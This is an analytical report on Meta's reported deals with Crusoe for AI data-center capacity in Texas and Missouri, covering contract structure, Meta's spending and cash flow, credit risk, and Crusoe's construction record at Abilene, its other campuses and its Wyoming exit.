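Flexibility is the reason that best fits the Crusoe sites, if the deals are leases. Li said that for 2028 and later, Meta wants to secure land and power now and decide on chips and other expensive equipment later. Buildings and grid connections last for decades, while accelerators may go through several generations in that time. By delaying equipment decisions, Meta could slow its spending on servers if people adopt AI more slowly than it expects.

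A build-to-suit lease at Childress would do this. Crusoe would provide the powered building in 2028, and Meta could choose its chips, possibly including its own, much closer to that date. Meta's most advanced announced accelerator is twice as fast as its current one and uses about 40% more electricity, according to Deutscher, so it does about 43% more work for the same power. A compute contract would make it harder for Meta to use its own chips.

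Meta's stated strategy is modest evidence that it signed leases with Crusoe rather than compute contracts. A compute contract for 2028 would have committed Meta to chips two years ahead, unless it could choose the hardware later.

The flexibility has limits, because Meta would owe rent even on an empty building. Rent is only about a quarter of the estimated cost of a compute contract, so Meta could still postpone most of the spending. El Paso's four-year lease gives it more freedom, but the leases it signed in July run for up to 20 years, so flexibility is presumably not its only aim.

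### What would Meta use the computing for?

Zuckerberg said on the call that training takes a substantial amount of Meta's computing. The rest runs its existing apps and a growing list of new products. Meta has not said which of these the Crusoe sites will serve.

The existing business is easier to measure. Meta uses language models to work out what posts are about and to predict which adverts people will respond to. It reports that improved advertising models increased ad clicks by 8.3% and conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as purchases) by 15.7% on Facebook in the second quarter. A change to Instagram's Reels raised the number of sessions by only 0.15%, but that is still a lot of sessions on an app with 2 billion daily users. These are Meta's own measurements, and they do not show how much more computing each improvement needed.

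Personal agents could need far more inference than a chatbot that runs only when someone types a question. In July Zuckerberg described agents that would work for their users around the clock, and Meta has since launched a personal agent under its Muse brand. But he also wants to use smaller, cheaper models for most requests and larger ones only for hard problems, which would limit the computing each user needs.

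Warrenton's limited backup power makes it better suited to training than to agents that have to run all the time. The same may be true of Childress, where Crusoe has announced no generators.

Demand explains why Meta wants more computing, but not why it chose Crusoe, these sites or 1.6 GW. Meta's $600 billion pledge doesn't explain those choices either.

### How big is the $600 billion pledge?

Meta's $600 billion pledge averages $200 billion a year over three years, but its capital expenditure for 2026 will be at most $145 billion. If the three years are 2026 to 2028, Meta would have to spend at least $455 billion in the last two, or about $228 billion a year.

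That is high but conceivable. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) cites a forecast from Melissa Otto of S&P Global that capital spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. If Meta's spending grew at the same rate from about $140 billion, it would reach $213 billion in 2027.

Meta could also reach the pledged total more easily by counting other kinds of spending. Reuters described the pledge as covering infrastructure and jobs, so it could include wages. It might also include rent, or money that BlackRock and Blue Owl put into Meta's campuses. Crusoe's spending on buildings for Meta, if counted, would add $20–26 billion, or 3% to 4% of the pledge.

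### Can Meta pay for all this?

Meta can comfortably pay its current bills, but its construction now uses more cash than its business brings in. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative in the third quarter of 2026 for the first time since it listed on the stock market in 2012, according to 信報's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Implied cash from operations |
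|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion | $30.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion | $31.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | $32.8 billion |

The last column is the sum of the other two. It shows that Meta's operations produced $2.8 billion more cash over the year. Capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion in the same period.

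This gives Meta another reason to rent, though it mentions this one less often than the shortage. To build the Crusoe campuses itself, Meta would have to find $20–26 billion over the next few years, with almost no free cash flow to draw on. If it rents, Crusoe and its investors raise that money, and Meta pays them back over the length of the lease. Li told analysts that Meta was looking beyond its own cash and borrowing to partnerships like the one with BlackRock. Leasing from an independent developer also uses outside money to fund construction, much as those partnerships do.

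Meta has twice raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure, from $125–145 billion to $130–145 billion in July and to $135–145 billion in October. It spent $72 billion in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE. Not all of the increase will pay for more computing. Meta (2026) attributed an earlier change in its forecast partly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to data-center costs for later years.

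Meta has declined to give a capital spending figure for 2027. In October it said only that it would keep investing heavily in its core business and new AI projects, according to 第一财经's *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026). The figure will understate Meta's AI spending because it excludes payments to cloud providers and most rent.

Meta still has large reserves. At the end of June it had $90.3 billion in cash and securities, slightly more than its $83.7 billion of debt. 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元 计划通过股权融资等方式支持AI投资* (2026) reports that cash and securities fell to about $82 billion by the end of September, and that operations generated $97 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year. At that pace, the $825 billion of commitments equals more than six years of operating cash. But Meta has longer than six years to pay, since some of the leases will not begin until 2036.

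Money is tighter in the near term. As of September, Meta had about $121 billion in purchase commitments due in 2027, close to a full year's cash from operations at the 2026 rate of about $129 billion. Some of the $121 billion is for cloud services, whose cost is already subtracted in calculating cash from operations, and some is for servers, which Meta counts as capital expenditure. Even allowing for that overlap, Meta has already committed a large share of next year's money.

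Lawsuits add to the pressure. On 21 October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about as much as the Crusoe buildings would cost, for violating the state's consumer law. Rijo calculates that interest on the judgment would be $3.75 billion a year. Meta intends to appeal but may have to post a bond or other collateral in the meantime. It has separately agreed to pay up to $18.6 billion, much of it over ten years, to settle claims about teenagers' mental health and privacy.

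More borrowing seems likely. According to 杨 in *四季度或再迎AI发债潮*, Meta sold $25 billion of bonds in April and indicated that it would not sell more dollar bonds before the fourth quarter. By October, investors expected another sale by year-end, and Meta had talked to European investors about borrowing in euros. It also announced a new class of non-voting shares, which it could use for acquisitions and other spending.

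### What does the cost of insuring Meta's debt show?

Investors have become more worried about Meta's debt, though they still think default is unlikely. They can insure Meta's bonds with a credit default swap, paying a yearly fee to a seller who covers the loss if Meta defaults. CNA's *Meta's credit risk indicator hits record high on increased AI spending plan* (2026) reported that this fee reached a record on 22 October, the day after Meta's results.

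The price of five-year insurance on Meta's bonds rose to 119.3 basis points, or about $119,000 a year for every $10 million insured. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as dealers commonly assume, that price implies about a 2% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also want a profit for taking the risk.

Meta's price is well below those of some other companies spending heavily on AI. Earlier that week, Oracle's reached 343 basis points and SpaceX's 242, according to 杨. Oracle is almost certainly Crusoe's tenant at Abilene. If lenders judge a developer mostly by its tenant, Crusoe should find it easier to borrow against a contract with Meta than against one with Oracle.

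Record swap prices may also reflect heavier trading. Trading in swaps on ten of the largest cloud and chip companies reached $140 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $17.7 billion a year earlier. Many buyers own the companies' bonds and want protection in case the companies issue many more. Their buying pushes up swap prices even without new information about Meta.

### Will the spending pay off?

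The argument over returns began well before the Crusoe deals. Meta's shares fell sharply in October 2025 when Zuckerberg announced that the company would spend more in 2026. He defended the plan by saying Meta wanted to avoid "underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A year later, Meta's shares rose more than 5% on strong quarterly results, then fell as much as 7.1% the next day, when its filing revealed the $825 billion of commitments. The fall can't be attributed to the commitments alone, because the New Mexico penalty and the new share class were also recent news.

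Investors worry that Meta has no obvious way to charge for much of this computing. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent theirs to other businesses, but Meta mostly uses its own, so it bears the loss alone if it builds too much (华尔街见闻, *Meta未来支出承诺飙至8250亿美元，信用风险指标创历史新高*, 2026).

Meta says AI already earns it money through advertising. Its advertising revenue grew 27% in the second quarter to $59.4 billion, and its total revenue grew 26% in the third. Some of that growth would have happened without AI. In the second quarter, Meta showed 14% more adverts and charged 12% more for each, and it attributes part of the price increase to a stronger economy and exchange rates. Meta also says its automated advertising tools handle sales worth $75 billion a year, but many of the advertisers who use them would have bought adverts from Meta anyway.

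Meta's advertising business is so large that a small increase in ad revenue could pay for the Crusoe sites. At the second-quarter rate, Meta sells about $238 billion of advertising a year. The estimated rent for 1.6 GW is $2.2–3.5 billion, or 0.9% to 1.5% of that. A contract that also included chips and electricity would cost 4% to 6% of ad revenue. Meta has not published an estimate of how much revenue the new computing will add beyond what it could earn with the computing it already has. Its total expenses grew 55% in the second quarter, while revenue grew 28%. Without legal charges and severance pay, operating income would have risen only 9%.

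New products bring in much less than advertising. Meta's apps earned $1 billion from sources other than advertising in the second quarter, mostly from businesses paying to send WhatsApp messages and from subscriptions. That was 73% more than a year earlier, but Meta's capital expenditure that quarter was 31 times as much. At that rate, this revenue would come to $4 billion a year, enough to cover the estimated rent for the Crusoe sites but not the chips inside them. Meta has also begun charging developers for access to its Muse Spark model, and more than a million businesses a week use Meta's agents to deal with customers.

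### Could Meta resell spare capacity?

Meta may start selling computing directly. Bloomberg reported on 1 July 2026, less than two weeks after its Crusoe story, that Meta was building a cloud business to do this. On the July call, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was considering such sales and expected to build a large business serving big customers, but he gave no date or detailed plan. He thinks Meta can earn a much higher margin by selling access to its models than by renting out the chips.

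JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth asked why Meta was buying computing capacity from other companies if so many wanted to buy Meta's. Zuckerberg answered that demand far exceeded supply, and that Meta would be foolish to sell all its capacity for a quick profit when it could use it to build more valuable products. His answer is reasonable, because a company can rent capacity for 2028 while selling a little of what it has in 2026, especially if today's buyers pay a premium.

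Resale would protect Meta against some mistakes. If its own agents proved unpopular while other companies' AI products thrived, Meta could rent its computing to those companies. But if demand for AI weakened everywhere, Meta would be trying to sell alongside its competitors, and the premium Zuckerberg described would disappear. The Crusoe sites are more exposed to this risk than capacity already in use, because they will open about two years after those offers. The contracts may also prevent Meta from renting them out, since commercial leases often require the landlord's consent to sublet.

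## Who else does Crusoe build for, and has it delivered?

Crusoe's other large customers are Oracle, Microsoft and Google. It has nearly finished its first big campus, at Abilene, Texas, about four months behind its original schedule. Campuses for Microsoft and Google are under construction and due in 2027, before Meta's sites. Crusoe lost its role in a 1.8 GW project in Wyoming in 2026, reportedly after Google raised concerns about its costs and timetable. Meta accounts for about a third of the capacity Crusoe had sold by June 2026, more than any other customer.

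### From oil wells to AI campuses

Chase Lochmiller and Cully Cavness founded Crusoe in 2018, and early on it mined bitcoin with waste gas. The company brought data centers in containers to oil wells, according to CommercialSearch's *Crusoe Builds AI Data Center in North Texas*. By 2022 investors valued it at $1.75 billion, Pasricha reports in *Crusoe Energy Valued at $1.75 Billion For Clean Bitcoin Mining*.

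The Abilene site also began as a bitcoin project. Lancium planned a mining center there on 800 acres and broke ground at the end of 2022. ChatGPT's success then made AI computing a better use for the land and power, and Crusoe started building AI data centers there in June 2024. Bookings for Crusoe's cloud service rose fivefold in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe hits $10B valuation to build gigawatt-scale AI data centers*.

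Crusoe therefore has a short record with large buildings. All those it has finished are at one site, and the oldest has been in full use only since September 2025.

### Did Abilene open on time?

Crusoe met its first target at Abilene but missed the target for the whole campus, which has eight buildings and a headline capacity of 1.2 GW. Oracle rents the campus and owns the chips, which OpenAI uses. Data Center Dynamics' *Crusoe begins construction on second phase of Abilene, Texas data center campus* gives the original schedule: the first two buildings would have power in the first half of 2025, and all eight would be complete in mid-2026.

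Crusoe (2025) said that it energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction, which would be on time. But an energized building has only been connected to power and may still need cooling equipment, interior work and chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates from satellite images, company statements and state filings that the first building was in full use by 26 September 2025 and the second by 24 December. Trucks and construction equipment were still outside the second building in September, three months after Crusoe says it had power.

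The gap was shorter for the third building. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists its planned completion date as 21 March 2026, and the building looked complete in a satellite image three days later. Epoch AI estimates that it was in full use by late May.

| Part of the campus | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 and 2 | Power in the first half of 2025 | Power by June 2025, according to Crusoe; full use in September and December 2025 |
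| Building 3 | Construction complete on 21 March 2026 | Looked complete on 24 March; full use around late May |
| All eight buildings | Mid-2026, later changed to the end of 2026 | Four in use by mid-2026, six by 10 September, and the last two around 1 November |

The November date is the least certain. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI assumed that those two would take as long as Building 3 had from a similar stage of construction. If its estimate is right, the campus was about four months late against the first schedule and slightly early against the revised one.

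Crusoe is responsible for only part of the time between finishing a building and getting it working. Oracle supplies the racks, so a chip shortage or slow installation could also have delayed full use.

Each of the first three buildings at Abilene reached full use two to six months after its target. Meta's first building at Childress is due in February 2028, so the same gap would put full use between April and August 2028, assuming Crusoe meets its construction date.

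Abilene provides another way to estimate how much of Meta's 1.6 GW would reach the computers. The campus's eight buildings have an IT load of 824 MW, and its headline figure of 1.2 GW is 46% larger. At Microsoft's campus next door, the headline figure is 34% larger than the IT load. If Meta's figure is also 46% larger than its IT load, its computers would get 1.1 GW.

### Has Abilene run reliably?

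Some buildings at Abilene went offline for days in early 2026 after winter weather affected part of the liquid-cooling machinery, according to unnamed people cited by Torrence, Lim and colleagues (2026) in the Bloomberg story *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns*. The same people said that Crusoe had trouble running the site's gas generators and that another company, VoltaGrid, came in to help.

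According to the same story, the outages strained Crusoe's relations with Oracle. Oracle publicly disagreed, calling Crusoe "a strong and reliable partner" and saying that it regularly considered new sites with the company. Oracle has reason to be polite because it will depend on Crusoe as a landlord for 15 years, but it also took delivery of at least four more buildings after the outage.

The cooling failure matters for Meta because Childress lies farther north than Abilene and will also use liquid cooling. The first Childress building will open two winters after the failure, so Crusoe may have fixed the weakness by then. Crusoe has not published an explanation of the cause.

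The generator trouble matters less for Childress, where Crusoe plans to use the grid, solar panels and storage, than for Microsoft's and Google's campuses, which both depend on large gas plants.

### Microsoft's campus next door

Microsoft is renting capacity that Oracle and OpenAI turned down, and Meta considered taking it before Microsoft did. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), published on 7 March, reported that talks on a larger Abilene campus had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta was then considering leasing the expansion site, and Nvidia had helped arrange its talks with Crusoe.

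OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, Sachin Katti, confirmed that the company had considered expanding at Abilene but had put the capacity elsewhere. On 27 March Crusoe announced that Microsoft would take the site (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

These talks make the June report about Meta more believable. Meta had already negotiated with Crusoe and lost or given up one site, and within three months it was reportedly under contract at two others. The talks are also modest evidence that Meta wanted a lease, since Bloomberg described the Abilene proposal as one.

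The 900 MW power plant at Microsoft's campus is probably the site's main power source, since it matches the campus's full stated capacity. The older campus's gas plant is only 350 MW, and Oracle has described it as a backup to the grid.

The first building should have power in mid-2027, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads*. Construction Digest says the whole site will be finished in December 2027 and will then provide 1.5 GW, while other accounts give 2.1 GW. The lower figure is probably IT load and the higher one headline capacity, because 824 MW at the first campus and 672 MW at Microsoft's add up to almost exactly 1.5 GW.

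It is too early to judge whether Crusoe will meet these dates. Site preparation had begun by March 2026, about 15 months before the first building was due to have power. Crusoe took a year to get power to the first two Abilene buildings, but those were smaller and did not need a new plant of this size.

### Google's campus near Amarillo

Crusoe is also building a campus of about 1 GW for Google in Armstrong County, 30 miles southeast of Amarillo, which it called Goodnight after a nearby village. Construction began in May 2025, and that November Google included the county in a $40 billion plan for Texas, The Texas Tribune reported. Google confirmed to Cleanview that it was working with Crusoe. Crusoe did not publicly name Google as the customer until September 2026, according to Data Center Map, so its silence about Meta at Childress is not unusual.

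Google controls this site itself. Trinetti (2026), in *Google's Goodnight Data Centers*, describes a "synthetic lease" arranged by Bank of America. In such a lease, lenders usually hold legal title while the company using the property bears most of the ownership risks. New Project Media's *Crusoe adds natural gas, storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix* reports that Crusoe agreed to sell the project to Google. Crusoe remains the developer, but it probably won't collect 15 years of rent the way it and its partners do at Abilene.

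The early plan was for seven buildings totaling 1,030 MW, at a cost of $29 billion. The campus now has six. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* projects an IT load of 1,006 MW by the last quarter of 2027, and Construction Digest gives August 2027 as the completion date.

Power could delay about half of it. The campus has approval to take 525 MW from the grid, close to the 530 MW that The Energy Mag gives for a first phase of four buildings. Much of the rest would come from a proposed 933 MW gas plant, which still had problems with its permits and water supply in September 2026. Cleanview expects the last two buildings to run entirely on gas, with no grid connection, so Crusoe could finish them on time and still have no electricity for them.

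The sources disagree on which grid serves the campus. Cleanview names the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the Texas Panhandle, while Trinetti says ERCOT can order the campus to cut its power use. Trinetti's account is more recent and gives more detail about the approval.

Google's campus also helps estimate how Meta's 1.6 GW divides between its two sites. State records list two buildings of about 485,000 square feet each, the same size as Building 3 at Abilene, and several of 805,000 square feet each, the size planned at Warrenton. Two of the smaller buildings and four of the larger ones would match Trinetti's total of 4.2 million square feet. If the smaller buildings each have 103 MW of IT load, like those at Abilene, the larger ones average 200 MW.

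Two buildings like that at Warrenton would have an IT load of 400 MW. At the first Abilene campus's ratio of headline capacity to IT load, their headline capacity would be 0.58 GW, close to the 0.6 GW left after subtracting Childress. The estimate fits Childress less well, since three such buildings would come to 0.87 GW instead of 1.0 GW. Crusoe doesn't use the same power level everywhere, as Microsoft's Abilene buildings have 336 MW each.

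### What happened in Wyoming?

In July 2025, Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass announced a 1.8 GW campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, called Project Jade. Tallgrass would build the power plant and Crusoe the data center. Lochmiller said the campus could eventually grow to 10 GW.

Crusoe did not yet have a customer. It approached Oracle, which doubted the power plan and was reluctant to work with Crusoe beyond the original Abilene campus, according to Torrence and colleagues' sources. By August 2025, Crusoe was telling investors that Google was considering the site.

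The project continued in early 2026, increasingly without Crusoe. In April the local utility, Black Hills, agreed with the prospective customer to order generating equipment. Crusoe left at about that time, Tallgrass officials later told Jean (2026) for *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center*, but almost nobody outside the project noticed.

Three conflicting public accounts appeared within three days in June:

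- **9 June:** Crusoe said that it had paused its work "at the request of our customer", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026).
- **10 June:** Black Hills Corp. (2026) said that the project had not paused, that Crusoe was no longer the development partner, and that service should begin in early 2028. The customer had already paid more than $200 million towards equipment.
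- **11 June:** Torrence and colleagues reported that Crusoe was under pressure to leave because Google had raised concerns about costs and the timetable. Google was working on a deal with the remaining partners.

Crusoe's spokesperson then said it had been in exclusive talks with a potential customer but had no signed agreement, so the earlier phrase "our customer" overstated the relationship. A person familiar with Crusoe's business added that Crusoe's budget was within the customer's range and that the company was still trying to stay involved. Google declined to comment, so its reported concerns rest on unnamed sources.

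The accounts can be reconciled. Crusoe had probably stopped work in the spring but still owned the local approvals through a subsidiary, so the other partners could not ignore it. Collins (2026), in *Crusoe claimed it “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*, expected them to buy Crusoe's interest.

Google bought the Wyoming site itself. On 6 November 2026, Crusoe said the sale completed its early work on the project, which had covered choosing the site, getting approvals and planning the power supply. Google plans to invest $17 billion in Wyoming (Dunya News, *Google acquires Wyoming data center site from AI infrastructure firm Crusoe*, 2026). The companies did not disclose the price of the site (Авдеев, *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД*, 2026).

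Crusoe's November account is accurate but incomplete. The company did find the site and get it approved, but it had also set out to build and run the campus, and a buyer that wanted Crusoe to do that would have had little reason to remove it. In *Jade Without the Builder*, an analysis for the energy data company Enverus, Kearl concluded that Crusoe now faced questions about its ability to carry out projects.

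Google kept Crusoe as its developer in Armstrong County, but that project was already under construction, and changing developers there would have been far more disruptive than in Wyoming.

Meta's position differs from Google's in Wyoming because Meta had a contract, according to Bloomberg's sources. It may still face the same problem if Crusoe's costs rise or its schedule slips. Whether Meta could replace Crusoe at Childress would depend on the contract and on Lancium, which owns the land.

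### Did Crusoe's June total include Meta?

On 9 June 2026, Crusoe announced that it had 4.9 GW under contract, which almost certainly included its deals with Meta. Besides Abilene, it listed two campuses in Texas, which fit Google's campus and Childress, and one in Missouri, which fits Warrenton. The total left out Wyoming.

The arithmetic supports this.

| Customer | Site | Capacity | Share of 4.9 GW |
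|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (reported) | Childress and Warrenton | 1.6 GW | 33% |
| Oracle, for OpenAI | Abilene | 1.2 GW | 24% |
| Google | Armstrong County | 1.0 GW | 21% |
| Microsoft | Abilene | 0.9 GW | 18% |
| Remainder, presumably Crusoe Cloud | Several | 0.2 GW | 3% |

The remainder is a plausible size for Crusoe's cloud in mid-2026, but it depends on how Crusoe counts Google's campus. The table uses the early plan's 1,030 MW. If Crusoe instead started from an IT load of 1,006 MW and added cooling, the four customers would account for all 4.9 GW, leaving nothing for the cloud.

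### How did 4.9 GW become more than 6 GW?

By 6 November, Crusoe had more than 6 GW under contract, an increase of at least 1.1 GW in five months. Crusoe did not explain the increase. The June figure almost certainly included Meta's sites already, so adding their 1.6 GW to explain the increase, for a total of 6.5 GW, would count them twice.

Part of the increase probably came from Jane Street, a trading firm that signed a five-year cloud contract worth about $13 billion. In September, MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation* described the contract as recent. At $2.6 billion a year, it would buy about 0.3 to 0.4 GW at the compute-contract prices estimated earlier. That leaves at least 0.7 GW of the increase unexplained.

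A new campus at Jayton, in Kent County, Texas, could account for much of the rest. Its two buildings would have about 0.4 GW of IT load if they are like the larger ones in Armstrong County, or a headline capacity of 0.9 GW if they are like Microsoft's. But Crusoe would count Jayton as contracted only if it had signed a customer, and none is publicly confirmed. Despite the speculation about Meta, "almost nobody knows who will move in", according to the summary of Udinmwen's story.

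Crusoe's proposal in Callaway County, Missouri, is at an earlier stage. Officials approved its tax break on 1 December 2026, after Crusoe announced the 6 GW figure. The project also has no publicly confirmed tenant. Meta has a reported deal with Crusoe in the same state, but so far nothing else connects Meta to this site.

With the new contracts, Meta's share of Crusoe's total fell to at most 27%, assuming that its own deals did not grow.

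Crusoe's pipeline is much larger, at over 40 GW, but it includes contracted projects, sites where Crusoe is negotiating with tenants, and other sites in what the company calls advanced development. If contracts stand at just over 6 GW, at most about 85% of the pipeline has no signed customer. The pipeline has not grown in the past year; Lochmiller put it at 45 GW in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

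Kearl told Jean that most developers like Crusoe have not named tenants for their announced projects because they don't have any. He expects 80% to 85% of planned data-center projects across the country to be canceled, partly because there won't be enough chips. If that rate applied to Crusoe, 6 to 8 GW of its 40 GW would remain, roughly what it already has under contract. Crusoe may do better than that because it has more large customers than most developers.

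### Who is funding Crusoe?

Investors have valued Crusoe at 11 times its December 2024 price in less than two years.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $350 million | $1.75 billion |
| December 2024 | $600 million | $2.8 billion |
| October 2025 | $1.375 billion | More than $10 billion |
| September 2026 | $3.9 billion | $30.9 billion |

The investment firms Mubadala Capital and Valor Equity Partners led Crusoe's October 2025 round (Crusoe, 2025). *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that both also led the latest round, with Atreides Management. The Wyoming setback evidently did not deter them. The September announcement covered only an "initial closing", so some of the $3.9 billion may have arrived later.

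Nvidia, also an investor in Crusoe, sells chips to the company and its customers, and helped bring Meta into negotiations over Abilene. Because Nvidia has these other interests in Crusoe's success, its investment is weaker evidence that Crusoe builds well than an investment from a firm with nothing to sell would be.

The new money would not pay for Meta's sites by itself. If the buildings cost $20–26 billion and lenders provide two thirds, as at Abilene, the owners must provide about $7–9 billion. That is around twice the September round, and Crusoe has other campuses to build, so it will almost certainly need partners at Meta's sites, as it did at Abilene. In October 2026 it also arranged a $700 million financing facility with Neuberger Specialty Finance for power equipment.

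Crusoe puts the total value of its contracts at more than $140 billion, according to Dina. Spread over 4.9 to 6 GW, this is $23–29 billion per gigawatt. A 15-year lease would come to $21–33 billion per gigawatt at the rents estimated earlier, and a five-year compute contract to $31–45 billion. Crusoe's average is within the lease range and below the compute range, so its customers, on average, seem to be paying for buildings and power and supplying their own chips.

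The total does not show which kind of contract Meta has. If Meta had signed a compute contract worth $49–72 billion, subtracting that and Jane Street's share would leave $55–78 billion for Oracle, Microsoft and Google. That would be $18–25 billion per gigawatt, which is low for 15-year leases but possible, especially since Google may be paying Crusoe for construction rather than rent. Crusoe has not said how it calculates the total.

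### What if a large customer leaves?

Four companies accounted for about 97% of Crusoe's contracted capacity in June. Losing one of them could leave Crusoe with a half-built campus and loans to repay, although a signed lease would normally require the tenant to pay once the building was ready.

Crusoe has lost expected business twice in 2026, and both times another large company wanted the site. Microsoft took the Abilene expansion within three weeks of the report that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped it, and Google bought the land in Wyoming. As far as is known, neither case involved breaking a signed lease. The quick replacements depended on a shortage of computing. If demand fell across the industry, Crusoe's four big customers would probably cut back together.

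The cloud service gives Crusoe a wider range of customers, but Crusoe bears the risk of being left with aging chips when a contract like Jane Street's ends, whereas Oracle bears that risk at Abilene.

Crusoe is also trying to sell smaller data centers. It builds units called Spark in its factories and trucks them to places with spare power, which it says cuts on-site work from years to weeks. Some already run in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and used car batteries. Lochmiller argues that answering users' requests needs far fewer chips in one place than training a model does, and told the Wall Street Journal that "you don’t actually need an Abilene to do that". A plant near Denver should eventually produce up to 1 GW of Spark capacity a year.

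Spark could reduce Crusoe's dependence on a few giant campuses, but it might also compete with them. If Meta wanted most of its new capacity for inference, it could in principle spread that work over many small sites. Childress and Warrenton make more sense for training, or for a company that wants a lot of power under a single contract.

### Can Crusoe build all of this at once?

To meet its schedule, Crusoe must build faster than it ever has. Abilene's 1.2 GW came into use over about 13 months, from September 2025 to November 2026. Microsoft's and Google's campuses, which total 1.9 GW, are due in the following 13 months, by December 2027. The first Childress building is due two months after that. Warrenton and perhaps Jayton would be under construction at the same time.

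Construction Digest lists DPR Construction, Southland Industries and Rosendin as builders at both the Abilene and Armstrong County campuses. Reusing an experienced team should prevent some mistakes, but delays for Microsoft or Google could keep skilled workers from moving on to Meta's sites. Crusoe has not said who will build at Childress or Warrenton.

Crusoe's main answer is to make more of the equipment itself. Its factories in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana produce electrical components that developers often wait a long time for, and it ships them to the site partly assembled. It also plans the power supply and the buildings together instead of one after the other. This probably helped at Abilene, where Epoch AI estimates that the first and third buildings each took about 16 months from clearing the land to full use, and the second almost 19.

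Crusoe has ordered gas engines to generate power. Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026) describes a firm order for about 438 MW and a letter of intent for another 310 MW. The engines are meant to run continuously, not just in emergencies. The announcement does not assign them to a campus, but they could go to a site waiting for a grid connection.

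Even with this equipment, the sites still need permits and grid connections, which could delay Google's last two buildings and Meta's Warrenton campus. Microsoft's first building, due to have power in mid-2027, will be the earliest test of whether Crusoe can keep more than one site on schedule at once. If it is several months late, Meta will have reason to doubt the February 2028 date for Childress.
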